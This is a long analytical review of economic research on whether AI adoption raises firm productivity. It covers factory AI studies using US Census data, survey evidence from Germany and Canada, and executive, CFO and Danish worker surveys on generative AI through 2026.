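Studies that ask firms whether they use AI, instead of counting their AI specialists, have found different results. In *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023) found that German firms using AI were significantly more productive. They used the German part of a European innovation survey, which for 2018 asked firms which AI methods they used and in which parts of the business. The result held whether they measured output by sales or by value added, and whether they measured AI use as a yes or no or by how many methods a firm used and in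 how many areas.

The researchers also followed firms over time and used instrumental variables, which gave a considerably larger estimate than the simple comparison. Mistakes in the survey answers may have hidden part of the effect in the simple comparison, or the instruments may have been related to productivity in some other way. The large gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution.

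*Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a compulsory Canadian government survey that about 15,000 businesses answer in each round. Among the more than 2,000 firms that answered in both 2019 and 2021, the researchers compared those that adopted AI between the two rounds with those that did not. The adopters' total factor productivity was 10% to 35% higher, but it was already higher before they adopted AI. The researchers found no consistent evidence that adoption made it grow faster.

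Their estimates of TFP growth are erratic. Relative to other firms, adopters grew significantly faster in 2020 and significantly slower in 2021 and 2022. They had also grown significantly faster in 2017, at least two years before any of them adopted AI, which violates the comparison's assumption that the two groups were on the same path before adoption. The researchers also grouped firms into only three size classes to calculate standard errors, far too few for the method to be reliable. The period also includes the pandemic, when many firms' revenue swung for reasons unrelated to AI.

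Other versions of the analysis showed no significant effect. In one that is less sensitive to extreme firms, the estimated change in TFP growth was about one percentage point a year, with a standard error of the same size. Like the American estimates, this result is consistent with either no gain or a large one.

Calvino and Fontanelli's OECD research covered 11 countries, not including Canada. According to Vu and colleagues, it found that AI use was most common among large firms and, to some extent, young ones. Large firms often already had skilled technical staff, good digital infrastructure and other assets that make AI useful. Vu and colleagues conclude that the higher productivity of large AI users reflects these assets as well as AI itself.

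### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some measure the use of AI and others measure the hiring of people to build it. That is only part of the explanation, because the Canadian study also measured use and found no clear gain. Babina and colleagues cite American research by Acemoglu and others, who used a Census Bureau survey and found no correlation between AI use and labour productivity, although robots and specialised software did raise it.

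Selection bias probably explains more of the difference between the studies' results. If German adopters were already more productive before they used AI, as Canadian adopters were, comparing users with non-users in a single year would overstate the effect of AI, and the German study's comparisons over time might only partly correct this. The American study is less exposed to this bias because it compared changes over eight years and firms' TFP in 2010 did not predict AI hiring.

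Firms may also use AI for different purposes. Rammer, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation*, linked AI to process innovations that contributed about 6% of the annual cost savings of German business, which should raise productivity directly. They also linked AI to about €16 billion of annual sales of products that were new to the world, or 18% of all such sales. They report that only 5.8% of German firms used AI in 2019, so AI users were far more prominent in new products than in cost savings. The strongest link was with new products, as in the United States.

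Some of the disagreement may only reflect imprecise estimates, since a statistically insignificant result is often compatible with a sizeable gain. Other published effects are too large for imprecision to explain the difference. Vu and colleagues cite research on Chinese manufacturers in which a 1% increase in the use of AI raised TFP by 14.2%. If that were true, using 10% more AI would more than double a firm's productivity.

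A delay between hiring and productivity gains may also help explain the result. Czarnitzki and colleagues describe a Finnish study by Bäck and others that, like the American one, identified AI investment from job advertisements. It found that AI raised productivity only at large firms, that the earliest adopters gained nothing, and that the gains took at least three years to appear. American firms did much of their AI hiring after 2014, so with a similar delay many gains would have appeared only after the data ended in 2018. This is consistent with the gains that Babina, He and Jiang later found for 2018 to 2024.

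## AI in American factories, 2012 to 2022: losses first, growth later

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to study what happened on production lines, which company accounts don't show. They used surveys and official records of tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Factories that used more AI were less productive than similar factories that used less. However, firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew slightly faster over those years than other firms. The researchers see this as a productivity J-curve, in which the early losses are real and caused by reorganising, not just gaps in the statistics.

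The AI covered by the surveys was software that recognises or predicts things, since factories answered before generative AI tools appeared in late 2022. *Made in America* (Hsu, 2026) describes a current example at a GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia, where cameras trained to detect errors watch the assembly lines. Training such a system costs about as much for a thousand ovens as for a million, so it pays best in plants with high output.

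### Two sets of factories

Most of the evidence comes from the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which American factories are legally required to answer. McElheran and colleagues helped the Census Bureau write new questions about AI for the 2021 edition. They analysed about 28,500 plants. The average plant had 170 workers, was 29 years old and made $11 million in annual profit. Plant managers gave most of the answers.

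In trial interviews, people resisted the idea that a machine might choose its own goals. The final definition of AI therefore covers systems that learn about their surroundings and make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The Census Bureau asked about AI in two ways, in case managers overlooked AI inside equipment or software they had bought. One set of questions covered six tasks: scheduling and monitoring production, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, equipment maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. The other covered technologies such as machine vision, speech recognition and automated vehicles.

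McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into a single AI index. Each use counts as yes or no, so a plant that uses AI for all its quality control scores the same as one that uses it for a tenth. They then divided each answer by its standard deviation across plants, which gives rare uses more weight. If 10% of plants use AI for scheduling and 1% use speech recognition, speech recognition adds three times as much to a plant's score.

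They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and then to 2021. These firms had 344 workers on average. A 2018 survey recorded which AI technologies they had used in 2017, and the researchers assumed that none had used AI in 2012, since adoption was still very low in 2017. Both datasets measure how much AI a factory or firm uses, not how many AI specialists it employs. They also include many smaller businesses missing from Babina and colleagues' study, which covered listed companies.

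### Few plants used AI, and few blamed a lack of skills

In 2021, about 23% of plants used any AI, and only about 8% of production relied on it. The figures fall to 13% of plants and 2.3% of production if only the technologies in the 2018 survey are counted. Yet 91% of plants kept at least some information digitally, and 65% used predictive analytics (forecasts from conventional statistical models).

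Even 23% probably overstates AI use in manufacturing as a whole. According to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the survey left out about 187,000 small and medium companies with a single plant. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies using artificial intelligence, by industry* reports that 95.2% of American manufacturing companies used no AI in 2021. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because they used different questionnaires and the 95.2% figure counts a company with 50 plants the same as a company with one. More recent figures cover only large companies. In a 2025 Deloitte survey cited in *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026), 29% of 600 executives at large manufacturers reported using AI across a plant or network of plants.

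Cost was the most common reason for not using AI or for delaying it, cited by 43% of managers. A further reason, given by 28%, was that they saw no use for AI, while 12% lacked expertise, 9% cited employees' attitudes and 1% cited uncertain regulation. Nearly 6% reported no barrier because their plant already used AI widely. These shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each manager gave one answer. If so, only about one manager in eight saw a shortage of AI skills as the main problem.

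Plants that used more AI also spent more on cloud computing and used more predictive analytics, but they did not own more computer equipment. They also monitored production targets and performance figures more closely. *More than plug and play* (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain, where firms with better management scores were more likely to adopt AI but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. Practices for measuring performance seemed to matter most. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI, and concluded that a lack of organisational readiness was a key barrier.

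### Small losses in ordinary comparisons

A simple comparison makes AI look very good for factories. The table shows how the estimate changed as McElheran and colleagues accounted for more differences between plants in 2021. Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

| Differences accounted for | Value added with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Other data tools, such as predictive analytics | +10.2% |
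| Computers and cloud spending | +8.1% |
| Size, industry, energy use, belonging to a multi-plant firm | +0.6% |
| Management practices, education, unions, type of production | −0.4% |
| Plant age | −0.3% |
| Capital | −1.3% |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears in the third row because plants that use AI tend to be larger. From that row on, the table compares plants with the same number of workers, so it measures labour productivity, which barely differs. The last row measures TFP, which is an estimated 1.33% lower in plants with more AI, a difference that is only just statistically significant. These plants produced about as much per worker as others but had more machinery, so they got less out of their inputs as a whole.

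Plants that were less productive in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021, though the link is weak, so some of the 1.33% gap may have existed before the plants adopted AI. The researchers had expected selection bias to make AI look better, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt new technology. The survey also did not record when each plant started using AI, so a plant still installing it looks the same in the data as one that has used it for five years.

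Comparing each firm with itself over time avoids part of this problem. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a 1.9% fall in productivity (95% interval 0.9% to 2.8%), measured as value added after accounting for workers and capital. Sales fell by 2.6%. Profits also fell, by about $4 million a year, but that estimate is much less certain. Trouble that began during the five years could still explain these losses, since a firm that is losing customers may turn to AI for help.

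### AI skills as an instrument

To separate the effect of AI from such causes, McElheran and colleagues used the managers' answers about barriers as an instrumental variable. They treated a plant as having access to AI skills, from its own staff or from outside, unless its manager cited a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The result is therefore a rough test of how access to AI skills affects a factory.

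The researchers argue that AI skills affect productivity only through the use of AI, because knowing about AI has little to do with running a factory well. Most plant managers had held their jobs for more than five years, so firms had probably not hired them for their AI skills. The researchers also accounted for each plant's management practices and the share of its staff with degrees, in case AI expertise was a sign of a better workforce.

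Plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. They also had 6.2% lower labour productivity, or −0.064 in logarithms. If their extra AI use is the only reason for this gap, then the effect of a full standard deviation of AI is the ratio of the two numbers:

−0.0639 / 0.0827 ≈ −0.77

Converted from logarithms, the estimate is a 54% fall in labour productivity. The same method gives a 44% fall in TFP, with a 95% interval from 13% to 65%, and an $11.3 million fall in profit, about as much as the average plant earns in a year.

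In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues reported an estimated TFP loss of over 60 percentage points, and MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeated a figure of around 60. The underlying estimate, −0.587 in logarithms, is the same in both drafts. The earlier figure came from reading it as a percentage, but it correctly converts to a loss of 44%.

The researchers also softened their claim about causes. In the April abstract they claimed "causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns", but in December they wrote that they did not intend the instrument to give definitive causal estimates, though they still concluded that early adoption causes losses.

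The estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the skills, about 3% of the sample by the researchers' estimate. These plants were 42% more likely than the average plant to belong to a multi-plant firm and 33% more likely to sell everything through electronic orders. But they were 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and 48% less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters. McElheran and colleagues suggest that such plants had good long-run reasons to adopt AI but too little data to train it well.

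### Reasons to doubt a 44% loss

The instrument shifts AI use very little, so the method multiplies the resulting productivity gap, and any error in it, by twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. If a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use really lowers productivity by 1.33%, the small difference in AI use between the two groups would explain only about 0.1 percentage points of their 6.2% productivity gap, and something else would have to explain the rest.

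Plants that named a lack of expertise as their main obstacle to AI may be more ambitious and more productive than the rest, with or without AI, and this alone could create the 6.2% gap. Their managers probably already see a use for AI and are willing to pay for it. If each manager gave only one answer, the other plants usually blamed cost or saw no use for AI, so they did not necessarily have AI skills.

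The group without a reported skills gap also includes managers who said AI was already in wide use. Their plants scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the AI index. By a rough calculation, these plants account for nearly half of the difference in AI use that the skills-gap instrument relies on. When McElheran and colleagues used this answer alone as an instrument, the estimated effect on productivity was slightly positive and not statistically significant, so the plants with the most AI showed no loss. They took this as evidence that managers who expected to gain from AI adopted it first, and that the survey question does not automatically produce a negative result.

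The researchers checked the instrument on two groups where AI skills should not affect AI use. Job shops make small batches to order, so an algorithm has too few repeated cases to learn from. Single-plant firms are often too small to justify the cost. In both groups, plants without a reported skills gap did not use more AI than plants with one. If the instrument is valid, their productivity should not differ either, and it did not differ significantly.

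| Group | Productivity gap between plants without and with a reported skills gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | −6.2% | −9.4% to −2.9% |
| Job shops | −2.1% | −7.8% to +4.0% |
| Single-plant firms | −1.1% | −6.5% to +4.6% |

The smaller gaps are encouraging, but both intervals include the −6.2% found for all plants, so the test cannot rule out an equally large gap where AI could not have caused it.

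The researchers defend the size of their estimate with a field experiment in India, in which better management raised factories' productivity by roughly 60%. That experiment shows that large effects are possible, but not that AI has one. The instrument's other results are also hard to believe together. They imply that one standard deviation more AI cuts a plant's workforce by 43% and its output per worker by 54%, which would leave the plant with only about a quarter of its value added. The comparison of firms over time also finds a loss, but the evidence for a loss of one or two per cent is much better than the evidence for 44%.

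### Unfinished goods, robots and lost routines

McElheran and colleagues also looked for direct signs of reorganisation, which economists usually have to infer. In the instrumental-variable estimates, one standard deviation more AI increased the yearly change in a plant's stock of half-finished goods by $2.9 million, against an average change of about $445,000. The number of industrial robots rose by about half. The fall in the workforce also counts as an adjustment, though the researchers could not see which workers left.

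Extra unfinished stock ties up money and space. Many American factories follow lean production, a system developed at Toyota that keeps little stock between steps so that workers notice faults immediately. AI fits more easily into factories that forecast demand and build up stock in advance, so installing it may disrupt a lean plant more. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where conditions are easier to predict, had a smaller estimated loss in labour productivity, at 33%, which was not statistically significant.

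Losses were largest at older plants. Those more than 25 years old had an estimated 76% loss in labour productivity, and their additional loss in TFP, compared with younger plants, was 68%. Younger plants showed no detectable loss, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a large loss or a large gain.

The researchers link the losses at old plants to management routines. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered the management score of old plants by 0.83 standard deviations relative to younger ones. The practices that declined most were having ordinary workers review performance figures and making production targets known to everyone. Such routines gather what workers learn on the line, so replacing those workers with automatic systems can destroy knowledge that the plant has built up over decades. If the British results also hold for American factories, plants that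 measure performance carefully are more likely to adopt AI, which then weakens that practice at the older ones.

To see how much of the loss this explains, the researchers multiplied the 0.83 by the effect of management on productivity in the Indian experiment and got a 32% loss, about half of the 68%. In April they had used the same data but different arithmetic and put the share at one third. In logarithms, the lost routines account for 0.40 of 1.13, or about a third. In percentages, the share depends on the order of events. If the plant loses its routines first, they account for about 33 of the 68 points, but if it suffers the other losses first, they account for only 16. A third is the more defensible figure because it does not depend on the order.

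According to the December draft, the estimate of the 68% loss already holds the management score constant, so any harm from lost routines should be in addition to the 68%, not part of it. The management scores also come from a single survey, so the researchers compared different plants and did not observe any plant abandoning its routines. Lost routines are a plausible reason for the losses at old plants, but the study does not reliably measure how much they matter.

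### The firms that lost were seldom the firms that grew

The evidence for later growth comes from the 55,000 firms. Each standard deviation of additional AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.84% more growth in employment, 0.47% in sales and 0.34% in labour productivity over the four years to 2021. Manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% in that period, so the firms that used more AI did better than the sector at keeping staff.

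The later productivity gain of 0.34% would make up less than a fifth of the 1.9% that firms lost between 2012 and 2017, although the two figures measure productivity slightly differently. At that pace, recovery would take more than 20 years. In a J-curve, productivity eventually rises above its old path, but these firms had not come close to that by 2021. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell when the net return becomes positive.

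Age made a large difference in both periods. The researchers estimated equations in which the effect of AI changes with the logarithm of a firm's age. They give these results for one standard deviation more AI:

| Firm age | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Labour productivity growth, 2017–2021 | Sales growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% | +1.9% |
| 13 years | 0.0% | +0.7% | +1.0% |
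| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% |

Young firms gained in both periods, while the oldest firms lost in the first and did not recover. A firm of average age, about 25 years, lost 2.0% and later regained a little. The average across all firms fell and then rose, but much of the fall came from old firms and much of the rise from young ones. Few individual firms seem to have gone through the whole J-curve, at least by 2021.

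McElheran and colleagues also report that AI was associated with roughly 2% faster productivity growth at younger plants. Their equation gives that figure for a firm about one year old. The firms in the sample already existed in 2012, so the youngest were about five years old by 2017, and for them the equation gives 1.1%.

Losses in the first period also varied with business strategy. The researchers used firms' answers about 14 goals to score how strongly each firm pursued new products and new markets. A firm with an average score lost about 2.4% for each standard deviation of AI, while a firm one point higher lost about 1.0%. Competing on low prices, or on high quality for existing customers, made no detectable difference. One explanation is that firms entering new markets can spread the cost of AI over more output. But *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) found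 that early AI use was more common among start-ups with venture capital, recent innovations and growth-oriented strategies. Such firms would probably have grown quickly without AI, so their later growth is weak evidence of AI's effect.

### How far survival flatters the growth

The growth figures include only firms that stayed in business until 2021. If AI pushed some weak firms into closing, the survivors would look better than AI users as a whole. McElheran and colleagues recognise this and write that the true long-run effects may be "less rosy" than their estimates.

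A slightly higher closure rate among AI users would cancel the gain. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and those that survive raise their productivity by 0.34% more than similar firms without AI. If 20 of the 1,000 closed because of the disruption, each after losing 20% of its productivity, the average productivity of all 1,000 would be slightly below that of the other firms. The draft does not report how many AI users closed, so readers cannot correct for this from the published results.

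Survival may also make the earlier loss of 1.9% look too small. That comparison includes only firms present in both 2012 and 2017, so it misses any that adopted AI, did badly and closed before 2017. The pandemic further complicates the second period, because firms that used AI also tended to use cloud computing, which may have helped them when offices closed and supply chains broke down.

### Gains at other plants

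AI in one factory may also help the firm's other factories. A system that has learned to spot a fault in one plant can be useful in every plant that makes the same part, and copying software costs very little. McElheran and colleagues tested this by comparing each plant's productivity with AI use at the firm's other plants. One standard deviation more AI use at those other plants was associated with about 41% higher labour productivity at the plant, even though the plant's own AI lowered its productivity.

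If the effect is real, it would help explain why studies of whole companies found no loss. Gains at a large company's many other plants would offset the loss at the plant that installed AI. A small firm with one factory would bear the whole loss.

However, the instrument for this estimate is the number of the firm's other plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise, which will nearly always be higher for a firm with 40 plants than for a firm with three. Large multi-plant firms tend to be more productive anyway, and the estimate controls only for whether a firm had several plants, not for how many. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from firm size rather than AI. Firms may also move orders away from a plant while it installs AI, which would raise productivity at their other plants without any gain for the firm as a whole.

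### Real losses or unrecorded investment

In the J-curve model, the dip comes from measurement alone, but McElheran and colleagues argue that factories actually lost output. When they presented the study at a conference in July 2026, they still attributed the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)".

The falls in productivity and profit do not settle the question, because unrecorded investment would produce both. In a plant with 170 workers, moving three people from the production line to build and test an AI system would reduce recorded output by nearly 2%. That is about the loss the researchers found within firms between 2012 and 2017. The accounts would omit the AI system, just as they omitted the forecasting system in the earlier example.

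Unfinished stock, extra robots and abandoned routines are harder to explain this way. A plant that is only building software has no reason to pile up half-made goods or stop telling workers their targets. These signs support the researchers' view that reorganising a factory itself causes losses. But they were all estimated with the same instrument as the 44% loss, so the evidence that the losses were real is weaker than the evidence that measured productivity fell.

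The difference matters to a factory owner because three workers who spend a year on an AI system may build something valuable for the plant, while a plant that loses its experienced workers and their routines may have to pay to rebuild that knowledge. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much time staff spent building and testing AI, which McElheran and colleagues did not measure.

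## Generative AI in firms, 2022 to 2026: gains on tasks, little in company accounts

The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied used AI to recognise faults and predict demand. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached most offices only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It has sped up many tasks in experiments, but three years after ChatGPT's release most executives still reported no effect on their firm's productivity. One might have expected generative AI to raise productivity sooner and with less reorganisation than earlier AI, because staff could use it without a data team or new equipment.

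### Faster work on single tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents with and without the assistant over the same period. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore during each chat. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

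In three field experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), software developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

AI changed work less when the work depended on colleagues. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave a random half of several thousand office workers an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. Workers who used it spent less time on email, which they could change by themselves, but about as much time in meetings as before.

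Few experiments have measured how generative AI affects a whole business. In one, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on their results. Owners who had been doing well did better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did worse.

### Why faster tasks need not raise a firm's output

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, including 500 support agents, and an AI assistant makes the agents 15% faster. If the number of customer messages stays the same, the company now needs only about 435 agents. Output per worker rises by about 0.65% if the company does not replace the other 65 when they leave. If all 500 stay, they have more spare time, but output per worker does not rise.

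A rough formula describes how a large saving on a task shrinks at the level of the firm:

gain in output per worker ≈ s × u × t × r

Here s is the share of working time spent on tasks AI can speed up, u is the share of workers who use it, t is the share of time it saves them on those tasks, and r is the share of the freed time that goes into work the firm can sell. If those tasks fill 30% of the working day, 40% of staff use AI, it saves them 20% of their time on the tasks, and half of the freed time produces something the firm sells, the gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.2%.

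AI use is still low in most firms. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that within most of them fewer than half of workers do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said they had, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to figures charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

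The value of r is harder to measure. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a Danish survey in which 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking chatbot output or drafting rules for chatbot use. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on such tasks, compared with 8% at workplaces that did not.

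The formula also assumes that the rest of the firm can keep up. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that AI has sped up writing code but not figuring out what to do with it. If a software company's managers can approve only 10 new features a month, programmers who could write 13 will still deliver 10. Some firms also hold back deliberately. Banks, for example, worry about who would be liable if an AI agent bought something the customer did not want.

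### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

The surveys behind *Firm Data on AI* ran from November 2025 to January 2026, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Central banks helped recruit the executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Macquarie University ran the Australian survey. The 69% of firms that used AI include some that used only robots or older machine learning. The most common use was generating text with a large language model, at 41% of firms.

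The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, it would save them 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. But use was rising quickly, with the British average going from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

In the March 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of executives reported that over the previous three years AI had not changed sales per employee, and more than 90% that it had not changed employment. The February version gave the share reporting no impact as over 80%.

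| Country | Firms using AI | Executives reporting no effect on productivity, past three years | Average gain expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |

Among the four countries, Australian firms used AI least but were the most likely to report an effect. Four countries are too few to show a pattern, and only 602 Australian firms took part, but the comparison gives no sign that wider use had yet brought larger gains.

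The average reported gain was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. If all of it came from the firms of the 11% of executives who reported some effect, productivity at those firms rose by about 2.6% on average. These averages are rough because executives chose between broad categories. The economists counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%. An executive who suspected a gain of 0.5% may well have chosen "no impact".

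The expected gain of 1.4% over the next three years depends even more on these assumptions. Twelve per cent of executives expected a gain of more than 5%, and assuming 7.5% for each of them adds 0.9 points to the average. Assuming 15% instead would raise the average to about 2.3%. Sixty per cent of executives expected no effect.

Executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from departures. In a separate survey, American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

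The economists have some reason to trust the forecasts, because executives' past predictions of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been close to what happened. But executives can check those predictions against company records and learn when they were wrong. The records don't show how much of the year's sales came from AI, so an executive can be wrong about its effect for years.

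### Two answers from finance chiefs

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. They asked about productivity in two ways, and the answers did not match. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

CFOs reported separately how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second, implied figure for productivity. Suppose a CFO says that AI raised output per worker by 5% to 10%, raised revenue by 1% to 5%, and left employment unchanged. The economists count the two ranges as 7.5% and 3%, so the reported productivity gain is 7.5% and the implied gain is 3%.

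| Average effect of AI on labour productivity | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by the reported effects on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The gap is too large to be a result of sampling error, and the economists found it again when they converted the survey categories into numbers in other ways. But the implied figure relies on the CFOs' own estimates of how much revenue AI brought in, not on the firms' accounts.

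Both averages reflect gains at a minority of firms. In their appendix, Baslandze and colleagues report a median gain of zero for 2025 on both measures. The implied gain was zero even at the 75th percentile, so at most a quarter of firms had an implied gain.

Most firms had not spent much on AI. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on it in 2026, or $357 per employee. Small firms spent about 65% of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and only 7% on hardware. Larger firms spent more on developing their own systems, but subscriptions, services and training still made up 54% of their AI spending. Baslandze and colleagues describe this as renting intangible capital. In the CFO survey, additional capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain, whereas much of the rise in output per worker when firms bought computers in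 the 1990s came from each worker having more equipment.

The J-curve is harder to apply to firms that rent their AI. A firm that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot builds few assets, so its hidden investment would have to be mainly the time staff spend learning to use it and changing how they work. That time could still be worth much more than the subscription.

The implied gain is also large relative to the spending. A firm with the median revenue and the median number of employees sells about $390,000 per worker, and 0.6% of that is about $2,300, more than six times the planned $357. The comparison is rough because it ignores the cost of producing the extra sales and combines an average with several medians. Even so, either the subscriptions return far more than they cost, or some CFOs credited AI with sales that their firms would have made anyway.

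The implied productivity gain for 2025 was about 0.8 points higher at firms whose CFO rated new or better products as a very important reason for investing in AI, and the difference was similar for reaching customers. Investing to cut labour costs had no clear link to productivity. Babina and colleagues also linked AI to new products, but at the listed firms they studied, staff grew as fast as sales. The CFOs expected little or no change in total employment, at least in the first two years.

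### Late revenue or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two figures mostly reflects revenue that has yet to arrive. Staff finish some tasks faster but spend part of the saved time experimenting and learning, so sales rise later. As evidence, they note that the 1.8% gain CFOs reported for 2025 equals the implied gain CFOs expected for 2026. The reported and implied gains are also close in each of the four sectors they compared.

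This match is weak evidence because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. A CFO who believes AI has made staff more productive will naturally expect sales to follow. The reported gain also rises in 2026, to 3.0%, so the gap stays at 1.2 points.

A rival explanation is that executives overestimate what AI does. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism may affect survey answers. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced software developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since the early-2025 versions used in the experiment, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current models. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant, since a CFO has to judge the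 speed of a whole company.

Executives also have reasons to sound positive about AI. One recruiter told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership teams because those executives could not adapt to AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), firms increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on earnings calls with investors. But Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

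Both figures could also be right. An analyst who goes from writing one internal report a week to two has doubled her output, and a CFO may count this as higher output per worker. But if nobody makes a better decision because of the extra report, it will not raise revenue, this year or later.

Repeating the survey after 2026 would help show whether delayed revenue or optimism explains the gap between the reported and implied gains. If the CFOs then report effects on revenue and employment that imply a gain of about 1.8%, that would support the delayed-revenue explanation. If the implied gain is still about 0.6% while the reported gain has reached 3%, optimism or unsold output would be the better explanation. Until then, the implied 0.6% deserves more weight because firm-level productivity is calculated from revenue and headcount. It is also closer to the 0.29% in *Firm Data on AI*, although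 that figure covers three years and the CFOs' covers one.

### Danish workers: same hours, same pay

The Danish study avoids part of this problem because it links survey answers to official records. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The economists then compared the pay and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived.

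They found no difference in either. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or shed staff at a different rate from others.

Employers influenced how much people used the tools. Where the employer did nothing, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where it encouraged use, supplied its own chatbot and provided training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Enthusiastic workers may have chosen such employers, so training and encouragement probably explain only part of the difference.

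*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an average time saving of 3%, or about 1.1 hours in a 37-hour week. If half of a firm's staff saved that much and used all of it productively, output per worker would rise by about 1.5%.

The study could not test whether productivity rose, because the firms' financial records ended in 2022. Unchanged pay does not rule out a gain, since a firm can keep the whole benefit of faster work as profit. These workplaces used as much labour as before, so any productivity gain must have come from making or selling more. The support company with 500 agents would have raised its productivity by employing fewer of them, but Danish firms had not yet reduced employment on a measurable scale.

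### Heavier use in 2026

The Danish records end in December 2024 and the executive surveys in January 2026, and firms have since used AI much more. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who all work for OpenAI or were paid by it, analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. The amount of text and code that the service generated for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold at organisations that had adopted the service by June 2025, so new customers explain only part of the growth.

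Employees used it mostly to write, communicate and summarise information, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows, and that its long-run value depends on whether scattered individual use develops into a capability of the whole organisation.

The amount of text measures what firms put in. An employee who asks a chatbot for a ten-page memo instead of a one-page memo generates far more text and may waste colleagues' time. Peck describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created.

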